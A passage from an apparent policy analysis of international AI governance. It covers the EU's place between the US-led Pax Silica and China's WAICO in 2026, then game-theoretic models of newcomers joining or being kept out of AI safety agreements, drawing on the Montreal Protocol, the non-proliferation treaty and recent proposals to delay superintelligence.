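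In 2026 the European Union faced competing American and Chinese organisations. The American one, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 as a non-binding declaration by the United States and six allies. The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions trustworthy AI systems, but its opening mainly concerns reliable supplies of AI inputs such as energy and critical minerals. The EU joined on 25 June 2026, a decision that infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* criticised as submission to Washington. On the same day 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). By then Pax Silica included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, and critics were calling it unfocused and non-binding, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

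The EU joined Pax Silica in the same month that it lost access to some of the best American models. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign citizens' access, and the company disabled its most advanced models for all users, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *Ursula von der Leyen*. The interruption lasted two weeks, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told G7 leaders and technology executives that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely, and said she looked forward to working with the United States on testing. There is no public evidence that Washington restored access in return for the EU's signature. Membership offered no obvious protection, since the cut-off applied to all foreign countries, including existing members.

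China founded its rival organisation three weeks after the EU joined Pax Silica. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that membership had reached 38 by 19 August.

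The United States considered making membership of Pax Silica exclusive. In August Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June declaration on AI opportunity. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* quotes its warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft said that countries could not take part in Pax Silica while belonging to competing initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it, though it did not name China. Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. Officials argued that overlapping commitments could undermine shared export controls and technical standards, according to IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides*. It is not known whether the State Department sent the letter.

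Expulsion would penalize members for leaving, or for joining a rival without leaving. The penalty may be small, because a non-binding group guarantees its members few benefits. Outlook Business mentions access to shared investment opportunities as one benefit members could lose. The June cut-off was a more serious reminder of what Washington could withhold, whether or not anyone intended it that way.

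China's reported offer to the EU came in October. The Brussels outlet Rapporteur reported that Beijing had proposed that the EU join WAICO and that the Commission had told experts from the member states about the proposal. *Κίνα προς ΕΕ* (Philenews, 2026), which relays the report, notes that no EU country belonged to the organisation and that Washington would see any alignment with China on AI as hostile. On 23 October, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that the Commission had received an official invitation, according to *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР* (Interfax, 2026). An informal approach would be consistent with both accounts.

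The Commission played down the Chinese offer instead of advertising it to get better terms. It may have been correcting the report, but it also had little to gain by claiming a strong alternative. WAICO could not replace American models or chips, and China was considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models, Outlook Business reported. If the EU valued the offer less than its existing ties to the United States, a threat to accept it would not have been credible. In November, China's ambassador to the United States called on Washington to join WAICO too, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

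The United States wanted to turn the Pax Silica group into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on 12 November that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Three days later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration without the EU. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether they did.

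The published terms of these arrangements are mostly about supply and cooperation. Their safety content is much thinner:

| Arrangement | Supply-chain and technology terms | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Reliable supplies for AI, including energy and minerals | General support for trustworthy systems |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure | A proposed working group on AI security and resilience |
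| WAICO, July 2026 | Common standards and help for countries with little AI infrastructure | A stated aim of coordinating approaches to safety, ethics and governance |

Neither China's offer nor Pax Silica was a rival safety deal in the sense of the running example, since none of the terms in the table would slow a developer down. Both matter to safety talks because they affect whom the EU depends on and whom it may cooperate with.

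The Commission has pursued AI safety in wider international forums. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Regnier said in October that AI risks were global and that the EU had to address them with partners around the world. He said it was already doing so at the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. He also named Pax Silica, where he said the EU raises its concerns and promotes its work under its AI Act. António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' summits, said before their 13 November meeting in Dublin that they would discuss both European independence in AI and international cooperation on governing it. A global pact would spare the EU from choosing between the American and Chinese groups, but Washington and Beijing would both have to accept common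 limits.

The EU has few visible gains from being courted by both sides. Foreign access to Anthropic's models returned after two weeks, but nothing public links this to European bargaining or guarantees that it will last. A footnote in the San Francisco Declaration records that some signers say "artificial intelligence" where the text says "super intelligence" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The footnote answers one of the European complaints, but other signers may have wanted it too. The EU also kept its own AI rules. No public account shows that it obtained joint testing, a promise of continued access or a limit on anyone's development.

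The EU's clearest response has been to try to depend less on both the United States and China. On 3 December eight European groups, including the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, pledged to cooperate on computing capacity, chips and models. Von der Leyen said that "the United States and China restrict access to advanced technologies" and that Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). If the projects succeed, the EU will have a better fallback and can demand more from either side. This will take time, because Mistral's models still lag behind American and Chinese ones. A stronger European programme would also be one more for a safety agreement to cover.

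## When and on what terms a newcomer joins

A and B may conclude that C would do less damage inside their agreement than outside it, and C may ask to join. They then have to settle when C enters, which rules it accepts and what it receives in return. C can bargain hard over these terms because of free riding. If A and B will hold back anyway, C may prefer to stay out and enjoy the safety their restraint produces without accepting any restraint itself.

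### What an extra party changes

In *Negotiation Arithmetic*, Sebenius treats the addition of parties in much the same way as the addition of issues. An extra party can let one side gain at another's expense. It can also create or widen the room for a deal, or destroy it. When all three parties must consent, a simple rule shows whether C widens that room:

change in the gain from agreement = value that C adds to the deal − C's fallback

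In the running example C adds 2 and its fallback is 0, so the gain rises from 10 to 12. Other numbers give very different results:

| Fallbacks of A and B | Deal without C | C's fallback | Deal with C | Effect of adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 | The gain rises from 10 to 12 |
| 6 and 6 | 10 | 1 | 14 | A shortfall of 2 becomes a gain of 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 10 | 5 | 12 | A gain of 2 becomes a shortfall of 1 |

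If A and B each have a fallback of 6, they cannot agree by themselves, but C adds enough value to make a deal possible. If each has a fallback of 4, they could agree without C, and C asks for more than it adds. C can then block the deal only if A and B need its consent.

A may want to invite C even if C adds little. When all three could make deals with one another, A's share in the core rose from 5 to 6 and B's fell from 5 to 4. B would have good reason to oppose the invitation, even though the total was larger. The original parties may therefore disagree about admitting C before they have spoken to C.

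Sebenius also warns that unintended complexity, transaction costs and the need for more information can upset these calculations. Two parties have one relationship to manage, three parties have three, and six have fifteen. If each state insists on inspecting every other state's data centres, the number of inspection arrangements grows much faster than the membership.

### Starting small or including everyone

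In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) study how the standards, order and speed of admission affect international organisations. They argue for starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others as their preferences move closer to the members', because such an organisation can reach deeper cooperation than one that starts with everybody.

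When states must agree unanimously, the limit they set can depend on when each state joins. Suppose A, B and C are negotiating one common limit on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. A wants 8, B wants 7 and C wants 3, and each can block anything stricter than it wants. If all three write the rules together, the limit will be 3. If A and B start alone, it will be 7. C can then accept 7 or stay out, and if it joins, A and B can refuse to loosen the limit.

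Trade agreements offer some evidence that wider membership dilutes cooperation. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), increased members' trade by less as more countries joined. Both made decisions by consensus. This pattern is consistent with dilution, but later members may also have had less to gain from the start.

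The trade-off is weaker if members can accept different obligations. C could begin with a looser limit of 3 and tighten it over time, while A and B keep theirs at 7. A and B would have to tolerate C doing what they had given up, which is easier when C is far behind.

When a group starts small, its early members may also write terms that a latecomer rejects. In June 1970, just as accession talks opened with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, the six members of the European Community agreed on the principle of equal access to one another's fishing waters. The rule suited the six because the applicants had much richer fishing grounds. In September 1972, 53.5 per cent of Norwegian voters rejected membership, and fishing was one of the main reasons.

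AI agreements could have a similar problem with technical standards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove how someone had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. States that did not help design the processor might suspect a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international review could settle most of these doubts, but very suspicious states may accept only a new design that they helped to make. They also suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. A country outside both blocs could trust this arrangement if it trusted the blocs not to collude. If A and B built such a system before C joined, C would have to judge whether they might collude.

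The choice between starting small and waiting for C depends on how long each would take and whether C would eventually join. Suppose A and B together get 7 a year from an agreement if C stays out and 10 if C belongs. Over ten years, ignoring interest:

- Starting without C and admitting it after two years gives A and B 2 × 7 + 8 × 10 = 94.
- Starting without C and never admitting it gives them 10 × 7 = 70.
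- Waiting two years to start with all three gives them 8 × 10 = 80.

Starting without C is better on average if C's chance of joining after two years is above 10/24, or about 42 per cent. If A and B had to wait only one year for C, the full agreement would give them 90 and the cutoff would rise to 83 per cent. If they had to wait four years, it would give them only 60, so they should start without C even if they expected it never to join. These figures assume that what C demands for joining stays the same, but C may demand more if it catches up while A and B restrain themselves.

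### Why each party prefers to be the outsider

Suppose three states can agree to slow AI development. If all three join, each gets 4. If only two join, the members get 3 each and the outsider gets 5, because it benefits from their restraint and keeps building. With fewer than two members there is no agreement and everyone gets 0.

| Number of members | Each member | Each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
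| Three | 4 | – | 12 |
| Two | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If C expects A and B to continue without it, C gains 1 by leaving. A and B would then continue, because they get 3 each with the agreement and 0 without it. The two-member pact is therefore stable, even though the three-member pact is worth more in total. A and B are also tempted to leave, so each of the three would like the other two to commit first. Redistributing the three-member pact's total of 12 cannot solve the problem if each can count on getting 5 outside, because keeping all three in would then take 15.

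A participation threshold can remove the temptation to stay out. Under this clause, an agreement takes effect only when named parties, or a set number of them, have joined. With a threshold of three, C can no longer get 5 by staying out. If it refuses, nobody is bound and it gets 0, so it should join and get 4. A and B face the same choice.

The threshold works only if C believes that A and B would give up the pact. But once C has refused, they could drop the threshold and sign a new agreement without C for 3 each. If C expects this, it will still refuse. A and B could make their threat more believable by requiring a new vote in each legislature before they could proceed without C, but legislators would face the same choice between 3 and 0.

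The threat is much more believable if a two-party pact would hurt its members. Suppose C is close enough to the front to take a decisive lead while A and B hold back, leaving each of them with −1. A and B would then abandon the pact if C refused, so C should join. A rival near the front may therefore be easier to pressure with a threshold than one far behind, although its refusal would also do more damage. This is an inference from the example, and it depends on C knowing how A and B would fare in a pact without C.

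A threshold can also increase a reluctant state's bargaining power. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, required ratification by at least 55 parties, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36.1 per cent, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Without Russia, which had 17.4 per cent, the remaining countries could reach only 46.5 per cent, so Russia had an effective veto. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and Vladimir Putin said this would help Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty took effect three months later.

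Naming particular states increases the risk. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 listed countries have ratified it. India, one of the 44, objected to the clause that made its consent necessary and has never signed. The treaty is still not in force, but its supporters have built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, which shows how far states may go with an arrangement whose formal conditions remain unmet.

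### How many states will join voluntarily

Economists have studied free riding mostly through environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) uses two models to study what states can achieve when no outside authority can enforce their agreement. In one, the number of members, their obligations and the outsiders' behaviour all depend on one another. In the other, states interact repeatedly and can only use punishments they would still want to carry out after a breach. In both models, agreements can do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource.

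A simpler model, which is not the one in Barrett's paper, shows how this happens. Each of n identical states chooses an amount of restraint, q. Every unit gives a benefit of 1 to each state but costs the state that provides it q²/2. A state outside the agreement provides 1 unit, considering only its own benefit. The k members of an agreement consider their joint benefit and provide k units each. The payoffs are

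member = k²/2 − k + n

outsider = k² − k + n − ½

A member will stay only if it gets at least as much as it would by leaving the other k − 1 members to continue. This condition reduces to

(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

so no agreement with more than three members is stable, however many states there are. With ten states, the results are:

| Members | Each member | Each outsider | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
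| None | – | 9.5 | 10 |
| Three | 11.5 | 15.5 | 16 |
| Four | 14 | 21.5 | 22 |
| Ten | 50 | – | 100 |

A fourth state would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three. If all ten states joined, each would get 50, but each would then gain by leaving.

Barrett's own results are less uniform. Rubio and Ulph (2006) explain in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* that members in his model choose their pollution cuts before outsiders do, and that a stable agreement can have anywhere from two members to all countries. He found this range in numerical simulations that allowed negative emissions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* notes that a stable agreement has at most three members if emissions must be positive. It also finds that adding trade to the model can make agreements considerably larger, but that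 total emissions are not cut correspondingly more.

The limit of three may be less of a problem for AI, because only a few states have advanced programmes and a small coalition could include most of the dangerous development. But states could be more tempted to stay out than these models assume, because an AI outsider might gain a lasting military or economic lead, while a state outside a climate treaty usually just pollutes more. Nobody has estimated the payoffs for real AI programmes.

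Eric Maskin showed in his 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society how free riding can affect the order in which coalitions form. In his model, parties arrive one at a time and existing coalitions bid for each newcomer, which can accept a bid or stay separate. Payoffs of 4, 3 and 5 illustrate the logic, assuming that separate coalitions cannot merge later.

Suppose A and B are already together when C arrives. They will give C 5 to join, because this leaves them 12 − 5 = 7, and they would get only 6 without C. But B could get 5 by staying separate from A, so A would have to promise B 5 and keep only 2. If A leaves B alone instead, both can bid for C. The winner forms a pair worth 6 and the loser gets 5 as the outsider, so neither will give C more than 1. A and B end up with 5 each and C with 1. Since A prefers 5 to 2, it never invites B. Even though every party planned ahead correctly,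 the result is a two-member pact worth less than the three-member one.

C arrives last and gets only 1 here, because no one is left whose restraint it could exploit. A free rider benefits from arriving late only if the others have already committed themselves. *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2008) shows that two of Maskin's results do not extend beyond three parties. It gives a four-party case in which bargaining wastes value even though forming a coalition never benefits outsiders. The paper still supports his view that a coalition's effects on outsiders can be crucial in preventing an efficient agreement.

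### Holding out for better terms

Even a state that wants to join may delay to get better terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this in two stages. In the first, two states bargain over which of two possible deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, so they hold out until one gives in. In the second, each decides whether to keep its promises.

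A deal that lasts longer is easier to enforce because a state that cheats has more future benefits to lose. But it also makes bargaining harder, because the winner enjoys its better terms for longer. In the equilibria with delay, if neither state gives in immediately, the average wait is

expected delay = (x − y) / {r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]}

Here x is what state 1 receives each year under its preferred deal, and y is what it receives under the other one. State 2 receives 1 − x or 1 − y. Each year without an agreement, state 1 loses c₁ and state 2 loses c₂. Both states discount the future at rate r, and a low r means they care a lot about later years.

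In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent. The more stubbornly contested outcome then takes an average of one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63 per cent. Changing only r gives these results:

| Discount rate | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 years | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
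| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

The delay also grows if the parties lose less by waiting. With r at 10 per cent, reducing both losses from 5 to 2 increases the average wait from one year to 2.5. If C loses little by waiting, because it keeps developing AI during the talks, it can hold out longer than members that need its restraint urgently.

Uncertainty about those costs gives each side another reason to wait. In a version of the model where each state knows only its own cost, a state with a low cost holds out longer to show that it can. With costs between 1 and 2 and r at 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 1.5 plans to hold out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.2 for about eleven. The states reach agreement when the first of them gives in. C's long refusal might therefore be a bluff or a sign that it can do without the agreement, and A and B may have to wait to find out which.

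Compromise offers may shorten these delays. Fearon's main model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually propose a compromise between them. In bargaining models where everyone knows what the others want and can make any offer, the parties usually agree immediately. When the parties have private information, long standoffs are possible but not inevitable. Fearon also lists other causes of delay, such as technical complexity and the need to build support at home.

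Fearon's model has only two states, so applying it to a newcomer is an inference, but it suggests a trial membership for C. C would have less reason to fight over terms that expire after two years than over permanent ones, and A and B would be less afraid of making a bad rule permanent. However, a short agreement gives every party less to lose by cheating near the end, so a renewable term with regular inspections would probably work better than a fixed end date.

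The model also helps explain why states sometimes negotiate without trying to settle much. States that expect nobody could enforce a deal have little reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon predicts that they will instead discuss ways to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements, or not bargain at all. The American and Chinese talks on incident warnings and testing methods fit this prediction, although political distrust could produce the same pattern. A third state might readily accept such a loose dialogue but demand much more once the parties were negotiating enforceable limits.

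### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer combined most of these ways of admitting newcomers. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a general framework that set no limits. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the same day. It required members to freeze their CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

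The Protocol would take effect only once at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This threshold protected members from bearing the cost almost alone, without giving any single country a veto. When the Protocol came into force in January 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for about 82 per cent of world consumption.

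Members also limited trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and agreed to ban exports to them from 1993. The Protocol also provided for trade bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the Protocol's limits, so the measures targeted free riding more than non-membership.

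In the three-state example, an outsider gets 5 and a member gets 4. A trade ban that reduced the outsider's payoff by 2 would leave it with 3, making joining the better choice. If the ban reduced its payoff by only 0.5, the outsider would still get 4.5 and would also need a payment of at least 0.5 to join. Members must be willing to enforce the ban. This was easier for the ozone treaty because the restrictions also kept CFC production from moving to countries without limits.

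Trade restrictions were less threatening to India and China than to smaller countries that relied on imports, because both had large domestic markets and could produce CFCs themselves. They used little per person in the 1980s, but they expected many more households to buy refrigerators. The Protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay the cuts by ten years. India and China still refused to join without money and technology, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the substitutes.

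In June 1990, members meeting in London agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. The fund would have 160 million dollars for 1991 to 1993, rising to as much as 240 million if more countries joined. Negotiators intended the extra 80 million for India and China. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

Making the extra money depend on India and China joining protected the contributors, who did not have to pay 80 million dollars and then hope that the two countries would accept the treaty. India and China also got some protection. The London amendments stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised finance and technology. Rich and developing countries had equal representation on the committee that ran the fund, so the recipients had some control over whether the promises were kept.

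The payment can work in the three-state example too. A and B get 3 each if C stays out and 4 each if it joins, so they could give C up to 2 between them. If each gives 0.5, A and B keep 3.5 each and C gets 5, the same as it could get by staying out. But A would then rather receive money than pay it. The ozone fund avoided much of this problem by limiting aid to developing countries with low consumption, so Germany or Japan could not refuse to join and then ask for the same payment.

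The United States initially resisted providing new money, partly because it feared similar demands in climate talks. The London decision therefore stated that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems. A party that pays one newcomer has to consider that any later applicant may ask for money too, even with a written disclaimer.

All United Nations member states had joined the Protocol by 2009, and the world has stopped using nearly all of the chemicals the treaty originally controlled. The separate effects of the trade limits and the fund are hard to measure, since members used both at the same time. The Protocol also had unusual advantages, because chemical companies developed substitutes and several rich countries expected to benefit from cutting CFCs even if other countries did not cut theirs.

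An AI agreement could copy parts of this design. Members could offer a newcomer safety tools, computing power or access to models, and provide them only after it joined. Copying the ten-year delay would be more dangerous. India and China used relatively few CFCs in 1987, so delaying their obligations did little immediate harm. A similar delay for a state close to the frontier of AI would let it overtake the members while they held back.

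### When a leading AI state would enter

Aarne and Petrie's report on security chips includes one of the few formal conditions for entering an AI treaty. Their model has two states. If both belong and comply, each gets a payoff of 1. If they race, the winner gets W, and the loser gets 0. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. With d for the chance of catastrophe and p for a state's chance of winning the race, the state will join if

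W × (1 − d) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 and 10 per cent as reasonable values for W and d. With these values, a state should join if its chance of winning is below about 74 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would stay out of an equal treaty. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, or if the laggard offered it something worth more than 0.08.

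The laggard can afford to do this. Its own chance of winning is 20 per cent, which makes racing worth only 0.27 to it. If value can move freely between them, it could give up as much as 0.73 of its payoff from the treaty and still do no worse than in a race. The table extends the calculation to other leads:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff from racing | Smallest concession needed | Laggard's payoff from racing |
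|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | None | 0.54 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

A larger lead increases the concession needed for a treaty, but it also makes a race worse for the laggard. With these values, the race is worth 1.35 to the two states together and the treaty is worth 2, so a deal is always possible. If winning were worth much more, for example with W at 2.5 and d at 10 per cent, the race would be worth 2.25 in total and no concession could persuade both states to join.

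Aarne and Petrie say only that the laggard could offer concessions. It might let the leader keep its more powerful existing systems, open its own data centres to inspection first, or lower trade barriers. An unequal limit would be the most direct concession, but it would give the laggard more reason to break the treaty. If the laggard conceded 0.08, its payoff would be 0.92, and it would comply as long as secret cheating gave it less than a 68 per cent chance of winning. If the two split the gain from agreement equally, the laggard would get about 0.6 and the cutoff would fall to 44 per cent. Fearon similarly finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states.

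These values are uncertain. Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent risk of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because they assume no coordination. They also acknowledge that governments would probably rather lose to a rival state than suffer a catastrophe that destroyed both. If losing a race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.13 from racing and the laggard 0.49, which would leave less room for a deal.

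This model covers only two states, so applying it to C is an inference. Suppose C is far behind and has a 10 per cent chance of winning a race against A and B. Racing is then worth 0.14 to C and membership is worth 1, so C has a strong reason to join. If A and B slow down without C, its chance might rise to 80 per cent. Joining on equal terms would then be worth less to C than continuing to race, so A and B would have to offer it better terms. They should therefore approach C before they slow down, or slow down only as much as they can while keeping their lead.

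C might also demand a say over later rules. In one version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, chips stop working unless a group of states regularly approves an update. A state whose approval is necessary could threaten to withhold it, disabling everyone else's chips, unless it won concessions. Letting some of the states extend the existing rules would reduce this danger. But if an extension needs a majority, any two of the three powers can block it and make demands of the third. C would therefore have to judge how likely A and B were to act together, as well as whether it had a vote.

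Two guarantees could make C less afraid of joining a system it did not control. The first is that the chips would return to a limited set of permitted uses when the approvers failed to agree, so that ordinary computing could continue. Aarne and Petrie consider this technically very difficult to build into early versions of the chips. The second is that the rules could be changed only to make them more permissive, which would protect C from new restrictions after it joined. They note that this would also prevent members from tightening the rules if they discovered a new danger.

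## Agreements that prevent entry

A and B can also work together to stop C from becoming a competitor. Two rivals with little else in common may agree on this, because a third programme would hurt them both.

Suppose C has no advanced AI programme yet but could build one. Its entry would cut the value of A and B's deal from 10 to 7 and leave each of them with a fallback of −2. A and B can prevent this by spending 1 between them, but neither can do it alone. If they agree, they share 10 − 1 = 9. The gain from agreement is 9 − (−2 − 2) = 13, compared with 10 when C was no threat and 11 when it competed outside their deal. The threat of C's entry gives A and B more reason to agree, although each gets only 4.5 instead of 5. They should be willing to spend up to 3 to keep C out, because its entry would reduce the value of their deal by 3.

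### The nuclear non-proliferation regime

The United States and the Soviet Union may have made a deal of this kind during the Cold War. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. One common explanation is that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which most states agreed to forgo these weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Another is that it was a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

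*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model. Most states prefer a world in which neither they nor their rivals have the bomb, so they comply voluntarily. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which they can do only if most other states need no coercion.

A simple example, which is not Coe and Vaynman's model, shows why. Suppose each superpower would gain 15 only if every state determined to get nuclear weapons were stopped, and stopping one means a loss of 4.

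| Determined states | Payoff to one superpower acting alone | Payoff to each if they share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | −1 | 7 |
| 7 | −13 | 1 |
| 8 | −17 | −1 |

With four determined states, neither superpower would coerce them alone, but both gain if they share the burden. If there are eight, the burden is too great even when shared. The grand bargain makes enforcement worthwhile by reducing the number of states the superpowers need to coerce.

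Each superpower also had to know that the other would not exploit its restraint, for example by arming its own allies, as the political scientist Julia Macdonald notes in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), where four scholars discuss the theory. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Newly nuclear allies then proved difficult to manage. China tested a bomb in 1964, after falling out with Moscow, and France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after its first test.

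Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. They document how both superpowers pressed other countries to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and withheld help from states that wanted the bomb. A data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply also supports their predictions. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

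One joint response came in August 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, several Western governments pressured South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa still built six bombs in secret, which it later dismantled.

States that gave up nuclear weapons got some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire them either. The superpowers could add to the treaty's benefits by making separate agreements with individual states, and American allies such as West Germany and South Korea had security guarantees backed by US troops. The promise of disarmament has been worth less, since all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. States invited to join an AI agreement might remember this if the leading powers asked them to hold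 back now in return for benefits later.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with allies caused the superpowers to collude. In the review forum, he argues that once the Soviet Union could match American nuclear power, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, and Moscow mainly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. If Nuti is right, two AI powers might cooperate against an entrant that threatens both, but either power might tolerate an entrant that is useful against its rival.

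More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. But the theory describes a world with two superpowers, and Macdonald asks whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that great-power competition is eroding the whole system.

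### Two proposals for AI

Two recent proposals would have the United States and China lead an agreement to delay superintelligence, but they treat potential competitors very differently.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and repeat this in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

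The AI Futures Project, another American non-profit, published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in the same month. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to slow research and delay superintelligence until 2040, but quotes no treaty text. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation and gives 2030 as the year superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, explained the plan in an interview for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

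MIRI's plan depends on keeping chips from states that refuse to join. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a closely related treaty text, lets members sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to outsiders. It recommends stricter limits on the equipment than on the chips, because chips last only a few years, while a country that joined, built chip factories and then withdrew could keep making chips for much longer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. Members would gather their own chips in monitored data centres, which would also stop outsiders from using them remotely for banned training.

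Plan A is more open to competitors that accept its rules. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up because he fears what a few companies or governments could do with sole control of the most advanced AI. His plan bans rapid advances driven by automated AI research and requires developers to publish how they train their models, which would help newcomers. The deal would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

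MIRI's proposal would apply the ban to researchers who move abroad. Members would make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, teach, host or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Researchers who continued such work in a non-member country would risk arrest. Members would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. They would also pay for former AI developers to do safer research, which would make it more expensive for an outsider to hire them.

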